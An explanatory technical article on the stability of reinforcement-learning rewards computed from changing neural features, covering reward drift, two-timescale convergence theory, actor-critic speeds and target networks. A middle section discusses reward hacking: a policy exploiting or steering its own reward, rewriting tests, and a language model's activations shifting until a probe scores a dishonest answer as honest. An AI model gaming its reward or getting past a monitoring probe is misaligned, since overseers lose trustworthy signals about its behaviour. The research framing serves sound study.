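# Stability of reward signals computed from representations that change during training

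## What does it mean for a reward to depend on features that change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the simplest cases, the reward comes from outside the system and follows a fixed rule, like the score in a video game. In other cases, designers compute all or part of the reward with a neural network. The network turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called its features or representation. Designers can use these numbers to calculate a reward based on how unfamiliar a scene is, how closely a robot's movement matches an expert's, or how honest a paragraph is.

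Problems can arise if that network keeps learning, because its features change and the same behaviour earns a different reward later in training. The system being trained adapts to the new reward, and its new behaviour may in turn change the features, either because they are trained on that behaviour or because they are part of the system itself.

### The basic machinery

The policy is the model in training. It maps a situation, or state, to an action; for a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. After each action the environment supplies a reward and a new state. Training aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with distant ones counting for less:

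G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. A quicker policy therefore does slightly better. The value function V(s) is the policy's average return from state s onwards.

One could learn V(s) by waiting for each episode to end and adding up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. It trains the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′:

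V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is a small step size. If V(s) is 2, the reward is 1, V(s′) is 3 and γ is 0.9, the target is 3.7, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.17. The target includes the learner's own estimate V(s′), so it changes as the learner updates, even when the reward is fixed. Practitioners often slow this change with a target network, a delayed copy of the learner that supplies the next-state estimate.

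Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by sampling behaviour and making whatever earned a high return more likely. Raw returns are noisy, so these methods usually subtract a baseline, often a learned value function. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action did than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does not use a learned value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

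If a change in the features raises all four rewards by 0.25, this normalisation leaves the advantages and the policy update unchanged, even though the plotted reward jumps. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change the advantages either. A change in the order or relative spacing of the rewards does, and dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify its effect. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had led by 0.5. In the variant that omits this division, its advantage would be 0.0075.

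### The reward as a readout of features

Let x be a situation, y the policy's behaviour in it, and t the training step. A reward computed from features has the form

rₜ(x, y) = gₜ(fₜ(x, y))

We call the network fₜ, whose features supply the reward, the reader. We call the function gₜ, which turns those features into a single number, the readout; it is often linear (a weighted sum). In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation for training language models against detectors of unwanted concepts. Their reader may be the policy itself, a frozen copy of the policy's initial parameters, or a separate model.

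The index t counts training updates, which need not occur at the same rate as actions in the environment. For this reason, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tracks time separately for interactions and for revisions of the reward rule. A designer may revise the rule at every interaction or keep it fixed for many interactions while the policy trains on it.

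Three things can change as t advances: the readout, the features, and the behaviour that the reward is applied to.

In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model changed the readout during training by issuing new weights for an added reward, while the feature map stayed fixed. The added reward was only about 5% of the size of the main one, too small to dominate, so the paper attributes the resulting failure to the changes in the added reward. Part of the damage came from reusing stored experience, as many learners do. A step stored at episode 1,000 still carried the reward computed with that episode's weights when the learner trained on it again at episode 5,000, when the weights were different. A common remedy, used in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), is to recompute every stored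 reward after each update of the reward model.

Features can also change while the readout stays fixed. Suppose the readout is 0.5 times one feature plus 0.1 times another, so a behaviour with features (0.6, 1.0) earns 0.40. If further training of the reader shifts its encoding of that behaviour to (0.9, 1.0), the behaviour earns 0.55. If the encoding had shifted to (0.5, 1.5) instead, the reward would still be 0.40. Features can therefore change a lot without affecting the reward, and refitting the readout alongside them can also cancel the effect of a change. For this reason, reward drift is defined as a change in the reward that the composite function rₜ gives to a fixed behaviour.

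The behaviour that the reward is applied to changes in every run, even when the reward rule is fixed. This alone can cause instability, so a run whose performance swings back and forth does not prove that its reward has changed. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied language models with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed answer checker. The policy still determined which answers were sampled. It also determined which prompts it could learn from, because when a group of answers is all right or all wrong, every answer in it has zero advantage. To isolate the effect, they collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained the original model to imitate them, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. In the worst case, a Llama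 model on coding problems, success rates ended an average of 12.4 points below each problem's best level, compared with 4.3 points after shuffling.

### Who supplies the features, and how old they are

A live reader is updated continually, a lagged reader follows the current network with a delay, and a frozen reader never changes. The consequences depend on which network the features come from.

The reward often comes from a separate network that learns from the policy's data. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classes as expert. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that such a reward is non-stationary because it is learned at the same time as the policy. They add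 that designers can at least observe and control it, since it is part of their own system. Curiosity rewards can also depend on a network that keeps learning. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, rewards the fall in a predictive model's error after the model updates. Language-model training more often uses a reward model that engineers train once and then freeze. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has changed. The paper's iterative method therefore retrains the reward model on the policy's recent answers, with 10% historical data mixed in.

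A reward computed from the policy's own activations, usually through a probe (a small classifier trained to detect a concept), can drift even if no other network is trained. Every update to the policy, whatever its purpose, also updates the network that computes the features used for the reward.

A reward can also come from the policy's output probabilities. A widespread example is a penalty for straying from a reference model, which subtracts a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward, where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y given prompt x. The numerator is live, while the reference in the denominator may stay frozen or be a copy that engineers refresh from time to time. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the drift exactly for a reward of the form α log π(y|x) + V(x). Between the start and the end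 of training, the reward for a fixed answer changes by

α log(π_end(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

With α equal to 1, an answer whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 gains about 1.39 from the logarithm, even though its text is the same. Subtracting a group mean would remove the prompt's term, which is the same for every answer in the group. The logarithm would remain, and is largest for the answers whose probability training has raised most.

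| Source of the features | Live reader | Lagged reader | Frozen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network trained on the policy's data | Discriminator in adversarial imitation; curiosity model | Reward model retrained between rounds | Reward model trained once, then fixed |
| The policy's own activations | Probe on the current policy | Probe on a delayed copy of the policy | Probe on a copy of the initial policy |
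| The policy's own output probabilities | Log-probability under the current policy | Log-probability under a periodically refreshed copy | Log-probability under the initial model |

A frozen copy of the model guarantees a fixed reward only if the probe that computes the reward from its features is frozen too. If engineers refit the probe, the reward drifts again.

### Splitting a rise in reward into behaviour and drift

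When measured reward goes up during training, the policy may have changed what it does, or the reward may have changed how it scores. A short piece of algebra separates the two. Let J(π, r) be the average reward of behaviour sampled from policy π and scored by reward r. Write π and r for the policy and reward at an earlier checkpoint, π′ and r′ for those at a later one. The rise that an engineer sees is J(π′, r′) − J(π, r). Adding and subtracting J(π′, r), the new behaviour scored by the old reward, gives

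J(π′, r′) − J(π, r) = [J(π′, r) − J(π, r)] + [J(π′, r′) − J(π′, r)]

The left bracket is the behaviour part, which is the new behaviour's score minus the old behaviour's score, both under the old reward. The right bracket is the drift part, which is the new behaviour's score under the new reward minus its score under the old reward.

Suppose measured reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70, but the old reward function scores the new behaviour at 0.45. Then 0.05 of the rise comes from the change in behaviour, and the other 0.25, or five-sixths, comes from drift in the reward function. To measure this, an engineer has to save the old reader and readout and run them once on the new behaviour, which takes little compute compared with training.

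The split between drift and behaviour depends on the order of the comparison. One could instead score the old behaviour with the new reward. If that score were 0.62, drift would account for 0.22 of the change and behaviour for 0.08. The two methods give different splits whenever the reward has drifted by different amounts for old and new behaviour, so anyone comparing runs should use the same method throughout.

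A larger caveat is that the old reward isn't necessarily more accurate than the new one. Engineers retrain a reward model on the policy's latest answers because the earlier model may misjudge them, so a large drift part may be a correction. Checking whether it is requires a measure outside the training loop, such as the share of problems solved. A high score under the final reward also doesn't show that this reward would be a good one to train on from the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 result by McKinney and colleagues that reward functions learned online from human feedback can fail to train a new policy. Such a reward may have worked only as the last in a sequence, with the particular policy that was trained alongside it.

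The same division appears within a single training step when the reward is computed from the policy's own features. Fel and colleagues write the gradient of their concept penalty as a sum of two terms. One changes which texts the policy samples, and the other changes the score of a fixed text. Both terms apply when the score is attached, meaning that the gradient flows into the features that produced the reward, but only the sampling term remains when the score is detached and training treats it as a constant. Even without a gradient aimed at it, the score of a fixed text can still drift from one update to the next, because the parameters that produce the text also produce the features.

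### Settling, steering and exploiting

This kind of loop raises two questions. The first is whether the policy and reward approach a state in which further training leaves both roughly unchanged. Otherwise, they may change each other in repeating cycles, some quantity may grow without bound, or the features may collapse until the reward barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad. The second question is how fast a reward can adapt before the learner becomes unstable, which is still unresolved according to Bahrpeyma's review of the field.

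The other question is whether the policy can steer its reward, meaning that it gets more reward by influencing how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task any better. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor yields 1. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child has learned nothing about which career is right, and has chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask. The example also shows that the two questions are separate, because the loop settles after one step even though the child has fully steered the reward.

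Both questions differ from the more familiar problem of a policy that exploits flaws in a fixed reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. The split cannot be used to detect this problem, because r′ equals r in such cases. The drift part is therefore zero, and the whole rise counts as behaviour even when the behaviour is bad.

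The usual term, reward hacking, covers both exploiting and steering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which fits both equally well. The taxonomy in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes both padded answers and the rewriting of tests, though only the rewriting alters the measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do separate the two in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define "reward tampering" as inappropriate influence on the reward process and exclude the mere gaming of a reward function.

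Drift can occur without steering. Suppose a language model earns reward when a reader scores its answers as honest. If the reader is fixed and happens to give hedged sentences higher scores, a model that learns to hedge is exploiting it. If engineers retrain the reader on new human labels, collected without reference to this model, and every score goes up, the reward has drifted without the policy causing it. If the reader takes the policy's own activations as input, and training shifts them until the same dishonest answer scores as honest, the policy has steered its reward.

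The last two cases differ in whether the reward rule would have changed in the same way if the policy had behaved or learned differently. The size of the drift part doesn't show this, so an engineer would have to rerun the reader's training with a different policy and compare. Steering in this sense doesn't require intention. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" for a policy that gets past its probe because it suggests an intent to conceal, when the gradient updates only followed a path that kept lowering the loss.

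## When do the reward and the policy settle if both keep learning?

A policy trained on a fixed reward has a fixed target, but if the reward also learns, each learner's target moves whenever the other updates. The best-developed theory of such pairs covers the special case in which one learns much faster than the other. The fast learner can then finish adjusting before the slow one has changed noticeably, so the coupled problem splits into two simpler ones, one nested inside the other.

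The theory is a branch of stochastic approximation, which studies algorithms that solve an equation by taking small steps based on noisy measurements. Stochastic gradient descent and temporal-difference learning are two such algorithms.

### Two updates at different speeds

Let u be the parameters of the fast learner and v those of the slow one. Either could be the policy, with the reward as the other. At step n they change as follows:

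uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + αₙ H(uₙ, vₙ, ξₙ₊₁)

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + βₙ G(uₙ, vₙ, ξₙ₊₁)

H and G are the update rules, ξ is the random data that arrives at each step, and α and β are the step sizes. The updates are coupled because H and G both depend on u and v.

Both step sizes must shrink towards zero so that the noise averages out, but slowly enough that each has an infinite sum and the learners can still move as far as they need to. The ratio of the slow learner's step size, βₙ, to the fast learner's, αₙ, must also go to zero. The choice αₙ = 1/n^0.6 and βₙ = 1/n^0.9 meets these conditions. The ratio is then about 13% at step 1,000 and 1.6% at step 1,000,000.

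Because the ratio vanishes, one can analyse the fast learner as if v were constant. Averaging H over the data gives a function h, and with small steps the fast learner approximately follows the differential equation

du/dt = h(u, v), with v held fixed

Suppose that under this equation u settles at the same equilibrium wherever it starts. The equilibrium depends on v, so call it λ(v). If u is the policy and v the reward, λ(v) is the policy that training would eventually produce if the reward stayed fixed at v.

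Over the much longer stretches of time in which v changes, u stays close to λ(v). One can therefore put λ(v) in place of u in the averaged slow update, g:

dv/dt = g(λ(v), v)

If this equation also has a single resting point v* that attracts every starting value, the pair should converge to (λ(v*), v*). Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, proved that it does with probability one, provided that the parameters stay bounded. Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, compare the effect to nested loops in which the inner loop finishes before each step of the outer one, although here the two run at the same time.

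The 1997 proof assumes that the parameters stay bounded, but one of the main worries about the loop is that they might not. The proof also requires noise that is independent from step to step, whereas the data in reinforcement learning are usually Markovian, meaning that the next state depends on the current one. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove both restrictions in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that both sets of parameters stay bounded with probability one, and then that the gap between uₙ and λ(vₙ) goes to zero and the pair (uₙ, vₙ) converges to (λ(v*), v*).

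Their argument concerns updates far from the origin. Dividing H(cu, cv, ξ) by c and letting c grow leaves only the part of the update that matters at great distances, and they assume that this part pulls the parameters back. They then show that the size of the fast learner's parameters, u, is at most K(1 + M), where K is a constant and M is the largest size that the slow learner's parameters, v, have reached so far. The fast learner's parameters can therefore grow without bound only if the slow learner's do, and the pull at great distances rules that out.

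Showing that the parameters stay bounded on average would not be enough. Mahadevan and colleagues give the counterexample of a quantity that, at step n, equals √n with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero. Its mean square is 1 at every step, but if the draws are independent, it will exceed any limit infinitely often.

The theorem also assumes that the data come from a Markov chain that has a single long-run distribution and that the learners do not influence. This assumption suits the paper's main application, an algorithm that estimates the value of one policy using data from a different, fixed policy. It matters for learned rewards because it excludes a policy that generates its own training data. Mahadevan and colleagues leave actor-critic methods, in which the policy itself learns, to future work.

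### Where deep networks break the assumptions

| Assumption | Deep networks with constant step sizes |
|---|---|
| The updates are Lipschitz: moving the parameters changes the update by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved | Fails over the whole parameter space, though it can hold within a bounded region |
| Both step sizes, and their ratio, shrink to zero | Fails by construction |
| For every v, the fast equation has one resting point that attracts all starting values, and this point is Lipschitz in v | Generally fails |
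| The slow equation has one resting point that attracts all starting values | Nothing guarantees it |
| Far from the origin, the updates pull the parameters back | Nothing guarantees it |
| The data have one long-run distribution, unaffected by the learners | Fails when the policy collects its own data |

Even a network with only two weights, p and q, can violate the Lipschitz condition. If the network outputs pq and is trained to output 1, with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for p is (pq − 1)q. When both weights are large, doubling them makes this gradient about eight times as large, whereas a Lipschitz update could only about double. Designers can avoid the problem by clipping the parameters to a bounded region.

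It is harder to keep the assumption that the resting points are unique. Swapping two hidden units of a network gives different parameters that compute the same function, so resting points come in multiple copies. These copies are harmless, but a network may also have resting points that compute quite different functions. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, works out which results still hold in such cases, and gives gradient descent on a non-convex function as perhaps the simplest example. For a fixed v, the fast learner may have several possible long-run behaviours. Each can push v in a different direction, so the slow equation only specifies a set of possible directions at each point. The slow learner still approaches a set within which it can keep moving indefinitely, but this set may be a cycle. Borkar adds that there is still no general rule for predicting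 which behaviour the fast learner will adopt.

Constant step sizes cause a different problem, which arises even when every resting point is unique. The noise never averages out completely, so the learners end up fluctuating in a neighbourhood of the resting point. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, put a limit on the size of this neighbourhood. They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that both equations pull strongly towards their resting points. Unlike Mahadevan and colleagues, they allow the learners to influence the distribution of the data. Once the effect of the starting point has died away, the mean squared error of both learners is at most of order

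α + β²/α²

The term α comes from noise in the fast learner, and the other term comes from its lag. Each slow update shifts the fast learner's resting point by a distance proportional to β, and each fast update closes a share of the gap proportional to α, so the fast learner trails by about β/α. The lag term is the square of this distance. Ignoring constants, it is 0.25 when α is 0.01 and β is 0.005, which is far larger than the noise term. Reducing β to 0.001 brings both terms to 0.01, and reducing it further hardly improves the bound. Lamouri and colleagues also construct an example whose error is of order α, so the α term isn't an artefact of the proof.

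For linear systems, Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) found in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that the variance of the slow learner depends only on that learner's step size, up to higher-order terms. In a nonlinear loop, however, a slow reward can pick up noise from a fast policy no matter how small the reward's steps are.

Constant step sizes can also shift the average position of the learners. Suppose the reward's update contains the square of a policy parameter that swings between −0.1 and 0.1. The parameter averages zero, but its square averages 0.01, which keeps pushing the reward in one direction. In *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) calculate this bias for data that the learners do not influence, and show that averaging the parameters over time does not remove it. Halving both step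 sizes halves the leading part of the bias. An engineer can then cancel that part by doubling the average from the run with smaller steps and subtracting the average from the other run. For example, if the larger steps give 1.10 and the smaller steps give 1.05, the corrected estimate is 1.00.

All this depends on the loop having a steady state near the resting point, which Madhusudanarao and Singh have to assume or verify separately. Local stability does not establish this, because it describes only small deviations and noise can produce large ones.

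### A loop with one policy setting and one reward weight

A very small model shows what a difference in speed can and can't achieve. Let x now stand for a single policy setting, such as how formal a language model's answers are. Let w be a reward weight that sets how formal the reward currently wants them to be. Measure both as deviations from a resting point at zero. The policy moves towards what the reward favours, and the reward responds to the policy:

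dx/dt = a(w − x)

dw/dt = b(cx − w)

Here a is the speed of the policy and b is the speed of the reward. If the reward stayed fixed, x would settle at w, and if the policy stayed fixed, w would settle at cx. So if the policy moves by one unit and stays there, w eventually moves by c units. The number c is called the loop gain.

In a nonlinear loop, the gain is the product of two slopes at the resting point. The first is how far the trained policy shifts per unit change in the reward, and the second is how far the retrained reward shifts per unit change in the policy. With many parameters, the gain becomes a matrix, but the reasoning is similar.

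Deviations in the model grow or shrink like e^(st), where the rate s solves

s² + (a + b)s + ab(1 − c) = 0

If c is greater than 1, the last term is negative and one solution for s is positive, so deviations grow whatever the speeds. Take c = 1.5, so that each extra unit of formality leads the reward to favour 1.5 extra units. With a = b = 1, deviations grow at a rate of about 0.22 and double every 3.1 units of time. Slowing the reward to b = 0.1 cuts the rate to about 0.04, so deviations still double, but only about every 16 units. After 10 units of time, the growing part of a deviation is about 1.5 times its original size, compared with 9.5 times with b = 1, so an engineer who stopped there might think the slower reward had solved the problem.

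Clipping can hide the same failure. If the engineer limits w to between −10 and 10, both variables eventually settle at one of the limits, and the training curves go flat. The limits the engineer chose then determine how formal the answers become.

When c is negative, a change in the policy shifts the reward's target in the opposite direction. With c = −9, a policy one unit more formal than the resting level moves the reward's target toward nine units below that level. In continuous time, this loop settles at any combination of speeds because a + b and ab(1 − c) are both positive. Training happens in discrete steps, however, each of which adds h times the right-hand side of the equations. With a = b = 1, the loop settles only if h is below 0.2, and above that it overshoots in growing swings. Slowing the reward to b = 0.1 raises this limit to 1.1. At h = 0.3, the swings grow by about 14% per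 step with the faster reward and shrink by about 13% per step with the slower one.

Training in full alternating rounds is an extreme case of taking large steps. Suppose engineers train the policy until it settles, retrain the reward until it settles, and repeat. Each round multiplies the deviation w by c, so with c = −9 it goes from 1 to −9 to 81. If they moved the reward only a tenth of the way to its fully retrained value, the deviation would vanish in one round, because w + 0.1(−9w − w) = 0. With c = 1.5, the deviation would still grow by 5% per round under the same partial retraining.

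In both of these examples the policy settles if the reward is fixed. Some policies don't. Let x now be the length of a model's answers, relative to a normal length, and let w be a penalty on length that engineers keep adjusting:

dx/dt = a(0.5x − w)

dw/dt = b(x − w)

Longer answers create pressure for still longer ones, so under a fixed penalty they keep growing. If the penalty w adjusts quickly, it stays close to the excess length x, which then shrinks at a rate of 0.5a. With continuous updates, the loop is stable only when the reward's adjustment rate b is greater than 0.5a, so slowing the reward too much to prevent instability causes it instead. With discrete updates, the loop also becomes unstable if the reward adjusts too fast. For a = 1 and a step of h = 1, it is stable only if b lies between 1 and about 3.3.

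| Loop, with a = 1 | Equally fast reward (b = 1) | Reward ten times slower (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1.5 | Deviations grow at rate 0.22 | Deviations grow at rate 0.04 |
| Gain of −9, discrete steps | Stable for steps below 0.2 | Stable for steps below 1.1 |
| Policy that runs away under a fixed reward | Deviations shrink at rate 0.25 | Deviations grow at rate 0.20 |

*Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) describes a standard test for linear systems that explains these differences. If the fast learner settles while the slow one is fixed, and the slow learner settles while the fast one is at its resting point, the coupled equations are stable once the speeds are far enough apart.

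With a gain of 1.5 and a fast policy, the policy settles at x = w, but the reward then follows dw/dt = 0.5bw and diverges. No difference in learning speeds can fix this. The loop with a gain of −9 passes both checks, and only the step size can cause problems. The length example passes both checks if the penalty is fast, but fails the first if the policy is fast, because the policy doesn't settle under a fixed penalty.

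Slowing the reward therefore helps if the loop is overshooting, only delays instability if the gain is above 1, and hurts if the policy needs a reward that reacts quickly. The same is true of other ways to slow a learner, such as computing the reward from a delayed copy of a network. To tell which case applies, engineers could freeze the reward and see whether the policy settles. If it does, they could retrain the reward on that policy, train the policy again, and estimate the gain from the sizes and directions of successive shifts.

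### Actor-critic learning and its reverse

Actor-critic learning is the standard example of two learners that update at different speeds. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function. The critic is not itself a reward, but the policy trains on the critic's output and the critic trains on the policy's behaviour, so they form the same kind of loop as a policy and a learned reward.

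Usually the critic learns faster than the policy, so it converges to the value of the current policy after each small policy improvement. This imitates policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy completely and improving it. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) reverses the speeds. In its critic-actor algorithm, the policy adapts quickly to value estimates that change slowly. This imitates value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each value estimate with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

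Suppose a single state has two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking the worse action has a value of 10, and always taking the better one has a value of 20. Policy iteration that starts from the worse action computes its value of 10, switches to the better action, and computes 20. Value iteration that starts from zero picks the better action immediately, and its estimates rise through 2, 3.8 and 5.42 towards 20.

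Both methods reach the same answer. With a fast critic, the estimate at any moment is close to the value of the current policy. In the reversed order, an intermediate estimate such as 3.8 is not the value of any policy, since every policy has a value between 10 and 20.

Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that the reversed algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the optimal values if the policy's parameters can range widely enough. The proof covers problems small enough to store a separate entry for each state. In simulations with up to 10,000 states, the algorithm matched ordinary actor-critic in accuracy and computing effort. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the algorithm to critics that compute values from linear features. On three benchmark tasks, the extended version earned slightly more reward than the alternatives,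 and on two of them it took about half as long to train as ordinary actor-critic.

Both orders work here because the reward is fixed and the problem has a unique set of optimal values. When the reward is learned, there is no guarantee that both will work. Changing how fast each learner updates doesn't move the loop's resting points, because both average updates are zero there. But it can change which resting points attract the learners, as in the length example.

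Which of the two learns faster also determines which problem is nested inside the other. If the reward learns faster, the inner problem is to fit the reward to the current policy, and the outer problem is to improve the policy as its reward keeps refitting to it. Adversarial imitation with a quickly trained discriminator works this way. If the policy learns faster, the inner problem is to train the policy on the current reward, and the outer problem is to revise the reward in view of the resulting policy. Retraining a reward model between long rounds of policy training comes closer to this case. Either loop may settle at a poor solution, particularly if the policy can influence its reward.

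*Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) describes actor-critic methods with similar step sizes for the policy and the critic as widely used in practice, and proves that a variant with momentum approaches a globally optimal policy. Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, argue that artificially slowing the policy's updates also slows convergence. They analyse an algorithm that updates the critic once per policy update and keeps the two step sizes in a constant ratio.

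The proof uses a version of the small-gain theorem from control theory. Errors in the critic disturb the policy's updates, and changes in the policy create new errors in the critic. If the combined amplification around the loop is below one, the errors die out. In the toy loop, the equivalent condition is that c lies between −1 and 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the loop with c = −9 violates it but still settles when the steps are small.

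The efficiency gain can be large. The method of Olshevsky and Gharesifard needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to bring the squared gradient of the policy's objective down to ε. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) gave the first such estimate for a policy that learns more slowly than its critic, and Panda and Bhatnagar list that estimate as proportional to 1/ε^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε at 0.01, and ignoring constants, the two estimates are 10,000 and 100,000 samples.

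The faster method has weaker guarantees. Olshevsky and Gharesifard assume a critic with linear features and independent samples from the policy's long-run distribution, and they confine the critic's parameters to a bounded region. Their result concerns the size of the gradient, and Panda and Bhatnagar point out that nobody had shown that such equal-speed algorithms converge with probability one. Vidyasagar cites actor-critic learning as a case in which the joint equations are unstable at equal speeds and become stable only when the speeds differ enough. These claims are compatible, since a method can reach small gradients under particular assumptions without being stable from every starting point. For neural networks, *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) shows that the gradient goes to zero in a set of limiting equations for the training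 process, but a policy with zero gradient need not be the best one.

In *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound*, Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe (2019) study linear systems in which two learners use step sizes that shrink as different powers of the update count n. They show that after some finite time, each learner's convergence rate depends only on its own step size. With step sizes of 1/n^0.6 and 1/n^0.9, the errors shrink roughly as 1/n^0.3 and 1/n^0.45. After a million updates, these factors are about 0.016 for the fast learner and 0.002 for the slow one. Judged by these rates alone, both learners should run at the same speed, with step sizes close to 1/n. But the toy loop with c = −9 suggests that a slower reward allows much larger steps before the loop becomes unstable, a benefit these rates don't measure.

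A system with a learned reward often has three learners, because the policy may have its own critic. Deb and Bhatnagar extend the theory to any number of learning speeds. Each learner must be negligibly slow compared with the next faster one, and each level must have a unique, attracting resting point. They apply this to reinforcement learning under constraints, such as a limit on energy use. The critic learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the slowest update adjusts a multiplier that sets how heavily the policy is penalized for violating the constraint. The multiplier is in effect a reward weight that changes during training, but there is only one per constraint, while a learned reader can have millions of parameters and many resting points.

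## What does a frozen or lagged copy of the network fix?

The best-studied lagged copy is the target network in Q-learning. It supplies value estimates rather than rewards, but it addresses a similar problem, because Q-learning also trains a network on a signal computed from that network's own changing parameters.

### The moving target in Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

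y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an update to one entry leaves the others alone. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so raising Q(s, a) often raises Q(s′, a′) too, especially if the two states look alike. If the target rises by more than the estimate does, the gap between them widens with every update.

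van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, study the three ingredients that together make this possible. They are training on one's own estimates (bootstrapping), sharing parameters between states, and learning from off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. A learner that follows its own policy also visits s′ and corrects its value there. Off-policy data may contain too few of those corrections.

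A target network computes the maximum with older parameters, θ̄, while training changes the current parameters, θ. There are two standard ways to refresh it:

Periodic copying: θ̄ ← θ, once every K updates

Exponential moving average (EMA): θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄, after every update

With periodic copying, the copy's age rises from zero to K updates and then resets, so it averages about K/2. An EMA mixes parameters of many ages, with an average age of about 1/τ updates. At τ = 0.005, the average age is about 200 updates, which periodic copying matches when K is about 400. Half of the EMA's weight is on parameters from the last 138 updates, and about 5% is on parameters more than 600 updates old.

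### Two states with values w and 2w

A classic example shows what this delay can't fix. A learner uses a single weight w to estimate the value of one state as w and the value of the next as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The discount factor is 0.95, and the learner updates only on the transition from the first state to the second.

The target for the first state is 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w. Without a target network, each update with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1.9w − w) = 0.09w to the weight w, so the weight doubles about every eight updates.

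Now freeze the target at 1.9w̄, where w̄ is the copied weight. The learner has a fixed goal and approaches it smoothly. After K updates with step size α, the weight is

w = [1.9 − 0.9(1 − α)^K] w̄

If K is large, w ends up almost exactly at 1.9w̄. The learner then copies this weight into w̄, which makes the next target 1.9 times larger. A larger K makes this growth less frequent but doesn't stop it. Over 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by a factor of about 10³⁷ without a frozen copy, 613 if the copy is refreshed every 100 updates, and 1.9 if it is refreshed only at the end.

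An exponential moving average (EMA) of the network also fails to stop w from growing. With τ = 0.005 and the same step size, w doubles about every 168 updates. The equations are the same as in the earlier loop between a policy setting and a reward weight, with a gain of 1.9, so slowing one side delays the growth but doesn't stop it.

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) explains the example by comparing two forces. The "target force" measures how strongly the copied parameter moves the target, and the "optimization force" measures how strongly the current parameter moves the prediction. Learning converges only if the optimization force is larger. In this example, the optimization force is 1 and the target force is 1.9, so learning does not converge.

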